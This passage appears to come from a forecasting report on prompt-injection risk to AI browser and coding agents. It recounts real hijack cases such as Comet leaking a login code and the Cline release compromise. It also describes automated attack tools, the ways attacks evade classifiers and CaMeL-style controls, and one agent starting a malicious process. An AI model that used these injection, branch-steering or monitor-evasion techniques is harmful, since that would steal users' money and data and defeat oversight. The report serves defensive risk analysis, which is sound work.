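Independent researchers usually test whole products rather than models. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that hidden text in a forum post could make Perplexity's Comet collect a login code from the user's email and post it publicly. The user had only asked for a summary of the page. The University of Washington's attack on ChatGPT Atlas and the leaks Wang and colleagues produced were similar demonstrations.

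Researchers are also examining products with the latest safeguards. Four Signals' *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) points to a post on the security blog Embrace The Red about Anthropic's coding agent, which has the same kind of protection that stopped every attack on Opus 5 in the browser tests. A successful attack on the coding agent would show that the browser results don't extend to every product with auto mode, though it wouldn't contradict them.

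A demonstration shows that an attack can work on a particular version of a product, but not how often it succeeds, because researchers rarely report failed attempts. Companies also often fix the flaw before or soon after publication. Repeated demonstrations against new versions are more informative, because they suggest that fixes have blocked individual attacks without removing the weakness those attacks share.

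### Losses from real attacks

Chen and colleagues collected injections from live websites. These show that ordinary users' agents encounter attacks, but they don't show how often those attacks cost anyone money.

In February 2026, Cline, a popular coding assistant, was using an AI agent to sort the problem reports that strangers filed on its public project page. A security researcher showed that text in a report could hijack this agent and lead to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Someone else apparently used this route to release an unauthorised version, which installed another program on users' computers. People who had never used the hijacked agent downloaded this version about 4,000 times. The extra program was not malware, so the damage was small, but the attacker could have chosen something worse.

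There is no reliable count of thefts through browser agents. Insurers have little claims data, agents leave sparse records of what they did, and victims may not notice the theft. In the Gray Swan competition, even Opus 4.5's replies gave no sign of the attack in about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action. A user who sees a normal summary has no reason to look for a theft, and may later blame a missing payment on something else.

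So a lack of public cases is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose agents make ten million unsupervised payments in a year and, as in the invoice example, one task in 10,000 meets an attack, q is 2%, and safeguards stop half of the hijackings. Criminals would then succeed about ten times. If one theft in ten becomes public, there is a 37% chance of no public cases that year. If the agents were ten times safer, the chance would be 90%. A year without public cases therefore multiplies the odds that the agents are the safer kind by only about 2.5.

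A single confirmed theft would be just as hard to interpret. It would show that criminals had found the attack worth trying, but it wouldn't give a rate, because it could be one theft in a hundred thousand payments or one in a hundred million. To compare real losses with the limits for tiers 2 and 3, a forecaster needs the numbers of hijackings and unsupervised tasks, and the companies that run the agents are best placed to supply both.

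## Limits placed around the model and how much risk they remove

A hijacked agent causes harm only if the software around the model carries out the harmful action. If that software will pay only suppliers on a fixed list, a planted instruction to pay a thief fails even when the model obeys it. Such limits lower a, the share of hijackings that get past the safeguards, or L, the loss from each one that does. They don't change q, the chance that an attack hijacks the agent.

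The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes deterministic controls, such as the supplier list, from probabilistic ones, such as a classifier that usually recognises an attack. David C advises designers to focus on deterministic controls. These are also easier to verify, because a reviewer can read the rule, whereas confirming that a classifier has a very low miss rate takes tens of thousands of trials.

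### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL, one of the first major deterministic designs, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that a plumber emailed. One model, the planner, reads this request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's latest email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program.

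At the extraction step, the interpreter passes the email to a second model, which has no tools. This quarantined model returns the amount and the account number, and the interpreter stores them as variables hidden from the planner. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can't send anything, and the program has no forwarding step.

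An attacker can still falsify the data. If a forged invoice gives a thief's account number, the program will run as planned and pay the thief. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

CaMeL ensures that the interpreter applies the policy but not that the policy is right, and a good policy can be hard to write. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example that blocks any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text. This would block the payment to the thief, but it would also block the payment to the honest plumber, because the amount is in the email. A more useful policy might accept an amount under $1,000 from the email but require the account number to match the user's address book.

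### The cost in completed tasks

The original 2025 evaluation of CaMeL used AgentDojo's 97 tasks. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL was much more secure in that evaluation than simpler defences, such as marking outside text or repeating the user's request after it, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

Later tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. But with no attack present, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a rival system. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have put it at a disadvantage. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences, including three that some of its researchers had helped to develop. It similarly found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced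 task completion the most on four of five models.

CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, partly because its planner has to write code for data it has never seen. An ordinary agent can look at a search result and work out its format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to give CaMeL's planner a description of every tool's output to get reasonable results. Even then, CaMeL lowered the success rate on a set of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models improve.

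Looser limits lower an agent's performance less, but they also give less protection. Progent, which restricts an agent to the tool calls its task seems to need, lowered performance by at most 7 points in Ma and colleagues' tests. An adaptive attacker still succeeded 7.7% of the time against GPT-4o-mini with Progent, compared with 52.4% with no defence. The 7.7% rate is 77 times the tier 2 limit for a targeted user, although GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model.

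### Gaps in CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly divide work among several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. When a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, text planted in the database ended up in the summary. The coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent sent the summary to the attacker as well as the colleague.

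Multi-CaMeL, the successor to CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, so no planner reads outside text. In its developers' tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the defense, so the design is better evidence of security than the 0% success rate.

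CaMeLoT, another successor to CaMeL, checks a whole plan before any of it runs. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so a plan that lacks a required approval fails only when it reaches the dangerous step. CaMeLoT maps the paths the plan could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as making a payment before approval. If it finds one, it sends that path to the planner, which can revise the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

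*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, offers a sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents write. An owner who relies on either system's guarantee should therefore restrict which programs the planner may write.

### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) generalises the approach. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six ways to achieve this, at least in part.

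| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it sits in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about its own document |
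| Dual model | The planner handles outside text only as named variables, which a model without tools fills in | Change the values of those variables |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

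Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten products, including a booking assistant. The assistant plans its search from the user's request alone, and a model without tools rates each hotel. A hotel can still plant praise for itself in its description, but it can't make the assistant copy the user's calendar into the booking form. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern limits what an agent can do.

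### Dropping an agent's privileges

David C relays a simpler rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule works even if nobody recognises the attack. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email couldn't pay from the user's account, because the stranger can't.

Almost every web page contains text written by strangers, so a web agent that followed the rule could do little more than an anonymous visitor. It could compare prices but not buy anything with the user's account. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers already offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent has no access to the user's credentials.

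Taken literally, the rule also prevents an agent from paying an emailed invoice. A designer can still allow the payment by splitting the task. A model without privileges reads the invoice and returns a supplier's name and an amount, and ordinary software checks both before it pays.

### Why open-ended browsing is the hardest case

The design patterns work best when the user's request determines which actions a task needs. A request to find a good laptop and buy it doesn't determine the shop or the steps at the checkout. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when the request leaves such choices open. With no defence, their fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of more precisely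 specified tasks.

Enforcing a policy also requires identifying what each action does. A tool called "send money" has a clear meaning, but a click at a given position on the screen might dismiss a cookie notice, delete an account or confirm a purchase.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from the screen. The planner writes a program in advance, with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a login page. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

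The researchers tested the design on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it. With the design, the agent completed 28% of them on a single attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. Some of the failures would have occurred without the design, because an unprotected agent wouldn't repeat all its successes. The single-attempt figure matters more for payments, because a user can't make a payment five times and keep only the best result.

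The adapted design is also still vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker disguises an advertisement as a cookie notice. Because the program already has a branch for dismissing cookie notices, the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Steering a task-specific plan, such as a transfer of funds, is harder because the attacker has to fool the agent at several points.

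### Checking what comes in and what goes out

Probabilistic safeguards suit open-ended work better because they don't need a plan in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-layer system for the company's coding agent. One layer scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to hijack it. The other is a classifier that checks each risky action before it runs. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the outside text or the agent's explanations, so neither can mislead it into approving an action.

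In Anthropic's tests, the action classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. Because the second sample was so small, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 8% to 30%. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the safety company Apollo Research later attacked the classifier, and that improvements cut its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

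Willison describes a case from August 2026 in which auto mode let an agent start a malicious process and then blocked the agent's command to stop it. Willison recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with restricted network access.

### When miss rates can be multiplied

The chance that an attack gets past two layers is

chance that both miss = m₁ × m₂|₁

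where m₁ is the first layer's miss rate and m₂|₁ is the second layer's miss rate on attacks that the first has missed. People often multiply the two overall miss rates instead, which is correct only if the layers fail independently.

If two layers of defense each miss 5% of attacks and fail independently, 0.25% of attacks get past both. Now suppose 90% of attacks are crude and both layers catch all of them. The other 10% are subtle, and each layer independently misses half of them. Each layer still misses 5% of attacks overall, but 2.5% get past both, ten times as many as before. An attacker who sends only subtle attacks gets 25% of them past both layers.

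If q is 2%, q × a would be 1 in 20,000 with independent layers, which is within the tier 3 limit. For the mixture of crude and subtle attacks, it is 1 in 2,000, which meets only the tier 2 limit. For subtle attacks alone, it is 1 in 200, which meets neither limit.

Auto mode's layers should be more independent than two filters reading the same page, because the action classifier doesn't receive the text that got past the scanner. But a forged invoice could get past both, because it contains no instruction for the scanner to detect and the payment looks like the one the user requested. The classifier can't check the account number because it has no record of where the number came from. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection. CaMeL's labels record where data came from, so adding them to a classifier may help more than adding a second classifier.

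Foerster and colleagues found that redundant checks can fail together. They compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and separately asked a second model to confirm where to click. Disguised advertisements and subtly altered images still got past these checks.

### Human confirmation

An agent can ask the user to approve each action, but Anthropic found that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. These users weren't necessarily careless, because most prompts concern safe actions.

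Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making auto mode the default, and people working on their own projects might have been more careful. Still, these biases can't easily explain such a large gap.

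The results also show that a second check can add little. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Together, the two would have missed 10.4% of the commands, compared with 11.0% for auto mode alone.

People may review more carefully when they have fewer and more meaningful decisions to make. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions, although some probably just wanted the work done differently. For a payment, one confirmation could show the recipient and amount, taken from the transaction itself instead of the model's description. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a careful reviewer can miss some attacks, such as private data hidden in an email as non-printing characters.

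In this forecast, a deployment still counts as high-stakes if a person approves only the plan, but not if a person approves every action. Anthropic continues to recommend human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Which tasks narrowing can make acceptable

Removing an agent's permissions can move a task to a lower tier. The table gives illustrative judgements for December 2026, assuming that the agent can't change its own limits and that, where tier 2 requires it, a provider or insurer covers losses from a single attack on many users.

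| Task | Tier without limits | Limits | Acceptable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying regular suppliers | 2 | Account numbers on a fixed list, a spending cap, and amounts that match an order | Yes |
| Booking a trip | 2 | Logged-out browsing and a prepaid card with a low limit | Yes, if bookings are refundable |
| Summarising one person's medical file | 2 | No web access, and a summary that only the file's owner can see | Yes |
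| Paying a new supplier named in an email | 2 | None that keeps the task intact, unless someone verifies the account separately | No |
| Answering strangers' emails from the user's inbox | 2 | None that keeps the task intact | No |
| Resetting staff passwords | 3 | A fixed menu of actions, with reset links sent only to addresses on file | Yes |
| Extracting figures from many people's records | 3 | One record at a time, numbers only, and no outside connection | Yes |
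| Running administrator accounts through a browser | 3 | None that keeps the task intact | No |

The tasks marked "No" need a more robust model, because their value depends on the agent acting on what strangers write. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. If the same rate held for hijacked web agents, q would have to be below 0.9% for tier 2 and 0.09% for tier 3. The lowest rate for adapted, state-changing attacks in *BrowseSafe++* is 7.9%, about nine times the tier 2 limit and 87 times the tier 3 limit.

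## Turning the evidence into a distribution over dates

Web agents do not yet meet the limits for tiers 2 and 3 on tasks that depend on text from strangers. The forecast needs dates by which they might meet them, with a probability for each date. The simplest way to get a date is to draw a line through past test results and extend it until it reaches the limit.

### A line through two results

On Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 5.5% chance of hijacking Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on 28 May 2026. The chance was 2.0% for Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July, 57 days later. If the rate falls by a constant factor, then

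halving time = 57 ÷ log₂(5.5 ÷ 2.0) = 39 days

Tier 3 limits successful attacks on a targeted user to 0.01%. Going from 2.0% to 0.01% takes another 7.6 halvings, so the line reaches this limit 299 days after Opus 5, in May 2027. It reaches the tier 2 limit of 0.1% earlier, on 9 January 2027.

The next result matched the line only by coincidence. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, 39 days after Opus 5, and scored 1.0%, half of Opus 5's original score. But Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks by then, so the two scores aren't comparable. Opus 5 scored 4.8% on the new version.

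Attack success falls much more slowly when measured with a different attacker. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that studies its failures and gets up to ten attempts per case. It succeeded in 54% of 50 cases against Opus 4.6 and 24% against Opus 4.8, which came out 112 days later. At that pace, the success rate halves every 96 days.

The table applies the same formula to six pairs of results.

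| Results used | Halving time | Reaches 0.1% | Reaches 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, 15 attempts | 39 days | January 2027 | May 2027 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, one attempt | 43 days | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| Sonnet 5 to Opus 5, 15 attempts | 15 days | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5, 15 attempts | Rate rises | Never | Never |
| Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, September test, 15 attempts | 17 days | October 2026 | December 2026 |
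| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, *SIR*, ten attempts | 96 days | June 2028 | May 2029 |

Three of the lines cross 0.1% before December 2026. An agent that reaches 0.1% on this benchmark may still miss the tier 2 limit, because a targeted attacker can keep trying and write new attacks. In September, Anthropic reported that a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, but attackers given 15 attempts at a computer-use scenario succeeded 4.1% of the time.

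### What the line leaves out

Two points always fit a line perfectly, so the fit can't show how far off the line might be. If the benchmark weights its 28 scenarios equally, a rate of 5.5% is equivalent to about one and a half broken scenarios and 2.0% to about half of one, so the trend rests on a difference of about one scenario. The single-attempt rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2%, and rounding alone means the halving time could be anywhere from 30 to 67 days.

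The forecast also depends on which models are included. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June, between the releases of the two models on the line, and it scored 5.9%, slightly worse than Opus 4.8. A forecaster who uses only the best model to date will always see progress, because a new model that does worse never enters the series. Using only the best models is reasonable for predicting when the first agent will meet a limit, but not when a typical agent will.

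All the models on the lines also come from one company. OpenAI's rate on the same benchmark barely fell between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and at that pace OpenAI would need about 135 more generations to reach 0.1%.

Finally, the 1,130 attacks were the same for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so the line leaves out attacks that nobody had written yet.

### When the attacker improves too

A better model tracks both sides. Let A be the strength of the attack and D the strength of the defence, and suppose that the odds of a successful attack depend on the gap between them:

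ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) = A − D

If A and D are equal, half of attacks succeed. Each point added to D divides the odds of success by about 2.7, and each point added to A multiplies them by the same amount. A test with fixed attacks holds A constant, so it can only measure changes in D.

On this scale, the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is 1.05 points, or 0.56 points a month. Getting from 2.0% to 0.1% requires a further 3.0 points. At the same pace, that would take about five months if attackers did not improve and 11 months if they improved half as fast as the defence. If they improved equally fast, the rate would stay at 2.0%, even though each new model would resist the old attacks better than the last.

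Attackers can also improve suddenly. The newer version of Gray Swan's attacker Shade raised the success rate against Sonnet 5 in coding from 0.3% to 19.47%, an increase of 4.4 points in log-odds. That is enough to cancel about eight months of progress at the pace of the 39-day line. If the defence improved at that pace for five months, the success rate would fall from 2.0% to 0.12%, but a new attack tool that added 4.4 points would then raise it to 9%.

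Something similar may already have happened in coding. Citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment. In Anthropic's July results, an attacker succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The scenarios probably differed, so attackers' progress may explain only part of the rise. But a forecaster who saw only the first result might have thought the problem was solved.

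The gap model oversimplifies by assuming that an attacker is equally strong against every target. The upgrade to Shade added 4.4 points against Sonnet 5 but 5.9 against Opus 5. Fable 5.1 may be a more extreme case. Anthropic reports that the stronger attacker succeeded against it only after a classifier had passed the request to Opus 4.8, and never in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

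If those requests were independent, the upper bound on Fable 5.1's own rate would be 0.13%, close to the tier 2 limit. This is the most encouraging result against any strong attacker in 2026, but it probably makes the model look more secure than it is, because Shade had trained on earlier models and the classifier may have diverted the requests that Fable 5.1 would have handled worst.

### Attackers' tools in 2026

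Researchers have automated much of the work of finding injections. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches an agent perform an ordinary task and identifies which parts of the pages influence it most. It then writes an attack for one of those parts, runs the agent again, and revises the attack if it fails. The operator only has to describe the task and the attacker's goal. The system found 44 attacks on four web applications, including three that crossed from one application to another.

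After a failure, Xiong and colleagues' attacker also records in plain language what seemed to block the attack and how a later attempt might avoid this. Lessons from Opus 4.6 made attacks on Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash more successful without further feedback from those models. On 50 new cases, the accumulated lessons raised success rates by 8 to 20 percentage points.

The researchers did not train the models behind this attacker, so it may improve whenever someone releases a better general-purpose model. The same release may also bring a better-defended agent, which is a reason to expect A and D to rise together. Xiong and colleagues' results show improvement in both attack and defense. Against Opus 4.8, the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded 4% of the time and the adaptive attacker 24%, but the adaptive attacker did much better against the older Opus 4.6.

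Criminals are also adopting automation. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 24 November that organisations in several sectors had, since September, reported attacks by people using AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined software made for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that they were exploiting old weaknesses, but faster and at lower cost.

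These were attacks by AI agents on organisations, not injections into web agents, so they can't be used to estimate q. They do show that criminals will pay for automated attack tools and can run them cheaply. Anthropic also found, from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, that the most dangerous users differed from the rest in how well they coordinated their tools rather than in technical skill.

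Cheaper attacks will probably raise e, the chance that a task meets an attack. This should have little effect on the forecast unless e exceeds 0.1, because below that the limit for targeted users is stricter, and it doesn't depend on e. Better attacks raise q, so they delay the forecast date more directly than more numerous attacks do.

Defenders can use the same tools. Futurescot describes an NCSC plan for "red" agents that search systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents that contain attacks as they happen. The NCSC nevertheless warns that advanced AI could shift the balance towards attackers. A developer can test an agent before release, but an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the developer missed.

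### Three routes to an acceptable risk

A trend line fitted to attack success rates also accounts for only one way of reaching the limits, a more robust model. The forecast should cover three routes.

- **Robust model:** attacks hijack the agent so rarely that it meets the limits with ordinary safeguards.
- **Surrounding controls:** attacks still hijack the model, but other software stops the harmful action. For example, a supplier might sign its invoices digitally, so that software could check a new account number without a person.
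- **Managed losses:** the harmful action goes through, but the owner gets the money back, perhaps because the bank holds each payment for a day and can cancel it.

Insurance belongs to the third route but cannot meet the limits alone, because it changes who bears a loss without making hijackings rarer. It can satisfy the tier 2 condition that someone has agreed to cover the losses from a single attack on many users. Meeting the limit on q × a still requires controls that reverse almost all thefts.

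The event to forecast is at least one generally available agent meeting a tier's limits on a task that, in December 2026, needs a more robust model. For tier 2, an example is paying a new supplier named in an email, and for tier 3, running administrator accounts through a browser. Tasks that tight limits already make acceptable, such as paying regular suppliers, don't count.

Let w be the probability that a route is the first to succeed by December 2036, and F(t) the share of that probability that falls within t years. Then

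chance within t years = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t)

The subscripts stand for the robust model, surrounding controls and managed losses. The weights sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that no route succeeds by the horizon. A forecaster who made them sum to 1 would be assuming that the problem will be solved within ten years.

### An illustration for tiers 2 and 3

The numbers below illustrate the method. They are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

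The prior gave agents a 53% chance of meeting the tier 2 limits within ten years and a 37% chance for tier 3. It left out test results, which now have to be added. The standard way is to multiply the prior odds by the probability of the evidence if agents will meet the limits by 2036, divided by its probability if they won't.

For tier 2, the illustration uses a likelihood ratio of 2. Models improved greatly on identical tests in 2026, and safeguards stopped nearly all attacks in browser tests. Both results are more likely if success is coming. The ratio is no higher than 2 because stronger attackers undid much of the improvement in coding. Odds of 53 to 47 become 106 to 47, or 69%. For tier 3, the ratio is 1.5 because no published test is large enough to tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. This raises the chance from 37% to 47%. Rounded to the nearest five points, the chances are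 70% for tier 2 and 45% for tier 3.

The next table divides these totals among the routes.

| Route | Tier 2: weight | Tier 2: share within 2 years | Tier 2: share within 5 years | Tier 3: weight | Tier 3: share within 2 years | Tier 3: share within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model | 25% | 30% | 70% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Surrounding controls | 25% | 30% | 75% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
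| Managed losses | 20% | 20% | 60% | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| **Not by December 2036** | **30%** | | | **55%** | | |

The dates for the robust-model route come from the *SIR* line, which reaches the tier 2 limit in about 18 months and the tier 3 limit in about 29. Both dates assume that attackers don't improve, so most of the probability should fall after them. The surrounding-controls route gets slightly earlier dates in tier 2 because working designs already exist, although they complete too few tasks. The managed-losses route gets later dates because insurers need several years of claims. It has little weight in tier 3 because nobody can undo the theft of confidential records.

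Each route contributes its weight times its share. For tier 2 within five years, the sum is 0.25 × 70% + 0.25 × 75% + 0.20 × 60%, or 48%.

| Illustrative forecast | By December 2028 | By December 2031 | By December 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 | 19% | 48% | 70% | April 2032 |
| Tier 3 | 9% | 27% | 45% | After 2036, if ever |

The median is calculated as if probability accumulates evenly between the dates in the table. Tier 3 has no median before the horizon because its cumulative probability is still below 50% at that point. Its two-year figure is lower than the prior's 13%, even though its ten-year figure is higher than the prior's. Agents have improved steadily in tests but are still far from 1 in 10,000.

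### How the median moves

The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time for tier 2. When a weight changes, "not by December 2036" changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Change | By December 2031 | By December 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 70% | April 2032 |
| Weight on a robust model is 40% instead of 25% | 59% | 85% | March 2031 |
| Weight on a robust model is 10% instead of 25% | 38% | 55% | June 2035 |
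| A robust model takes twice as long | 40% | 63% | February 2034 |
| Surrounding controls come sooner: 60% within two years, 90% within five | 52% | 70% | September 2031 |
| No weight on managed losses | 36% | 50% | December 2036 |

Removing managed losses moves the median most, by more than four and a half years, but the evidence for that route is mainly an analogy with payment fraud. The row without managed losses suits an owner who considers a stolen and refunded payment a failure. Making surrounding controls arrive earlier has much less effect, because the total probability stays the same.

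The median is more sensitive to pessimistic changes than to optimistic ones. Taking 15 points from the robust model delays the median by about three years, while adding 15 points brings it forward by one. Probability accumulates slowly after 2031, so a small loss takes years to make up. For the same reason, tier 3 currently has no median, but ten more points for a robust model would give it one in October 2035.

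Changing one input at a time also understates the uncertainty, because the routes can fail together. A new attack tool that hijacks more models may also get past the classifiers around them, and insurers may withdraw after a large theft. If the robust-model route has only a 10% chance of working and the managed-losses route has none, the ten-year chance for tier 2 falls to 35%.

### The delay before anyone can show it

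These dates are for when an agent meets the limits, but it may not be possible to show that it does until much later. The delay comes mostly from the number of independent trials needed, about 3,700 without a successful attack for tier 2 and 36,900 for tier 3. If testers could build 200 independent scenarios a month, which is more than Anthropic's whole browser test contains, they would need about 18 months for tier 2 and 15 years for tier 3.

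Companies replace their models faster than that. Anthropic released at least five between late May and late September 2026, and a result for one does not automatically apply to the next. Even existing tests can lag behind a release. Anthropic was still setting up the live bug bounty for Opus 5 when the model came out. Mistakes also take time to surface, as with the runs that Gray Swan had labelled "without thinking".

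A record of real use could replace some of the testing. But cautious owners will want to see that record before they give agents high-stakes tasks, and it can come only from owners who have already done so. Starting with small, capped payments would partly solve this problem, though criminals may not bother to attack an agent until it handles larger payments.

Automated attackers shorten the delay because a system like *MUZZLE* can produce test scenarios as well as real attacks. If automation let testers build 1,000 independent scenarios a month, tier 3 would take about three years instead of 15. The delay is also shorter when an agent meets the limits through a fixed rule, because a reviewer can check the rule directly.

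If it takes 18 months to show that an agent meets the limits for tier 2, the illustrative median date for showing it is October 2033. The chance of showing it by December 2036 is 63%, compared with a 70% chance that an agent meets the limits by then. For tier 3, a three-year delay means the chance of meeting the limits by that date is 45%, but the chance of showing it is 34%. Companies may well deploy agents during these delays, and some of those deployments will be safe without anyone being able to prove it.

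### Published forecasts and expert statements

There is almost nothing to compare these figures with. Metaculus and Manifold, sites where the public forecasts events, appear to have no question on when web agents will meet a stated security limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of experts and skilled forecasters seem to lack one too, as do surveys of AI researchers.

Developers have commented on agent security without giving dates or probabilities. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Opus 4.5, called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and stated the aim of having agents handle high-value tasks without significant risk of injection. Eight months later, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny describing Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully". OpenAI expects to work on the problem for years, which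 is compatible with almost any date in the illustration.

These statements are weak evidence about timing. Developers know their own systems best, but they also have products to sell. "Very hard" could describe an attack success rate of 1% or of 0.01%, so Cherny's description and OpenAI's doubts about a complete fix could both be accurate.

Official forecasts are more specific, but they concern attackers. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, saw a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in attacks. He gave this warning on 3 November, when experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the agency reported its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks.

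According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC also expects that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. On the NCSC's fixed probability scale, "likely" means roughly 55% to 75%. A forecaster who accepts this estimate has a reason to assign later dates to the robust-model route, since the same attackers could use their tools against web agents. The estimate doesn't include a probability that they will.

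## Writing questions that can be settled and scoring the answers

The illustrative forecast gives agents a 48% chance of meeting the tier 2 limits by December 2031. Judging that forecast requires a question that will have a definite answer in 2031 and a rule for scoring the probabilities. Forecasters should fix both before anyone knows the outcome.

### Why "secure enough by 2029" fails as a question

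People could use results that Anthropic published in September 2026 to settle "agents will be secure enough by 2029" either way. In the browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded with safeguards on, but in the coding test, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario hijacked the same model at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

The sentence doesn't specify the agent's task, how rare hijackings must be, how hard the attacker may try, or who decides. Even "by 2029" could mean the start or the end of the year. The table adds the missing details.

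| Element | Vague wording | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Tier and task | "Agents" | At least one generally available agent, paying new suppliers named in emails with no human checking each action (tier 2) |
| Threshold | "Secure enough" | A 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the share of scenarios in which an attacker diverts the money |
| Test | None | The product as sold, with safeguards on, against an adaptive attacker in independent scenarios that the developer has not seen |
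| Attempt budget | None | 100 attempts per scenario, of which a single success counts as a failure for the agent |
| Source | None | A public report by a tester with no stake in the result, with three named judges to settle disputes |
| Date | "By 2029" | Published by 31 December 2029 |

An agent could pass by having no failures in about 3,700 scenarios, which would take up to 370,000 attempts. Saban's automated attacker cost roughly ten cents per attempt, and at that price the attempts would cost up to $37,000. A stronger attacker would cost more, and building the scenarios would probably cost more still.

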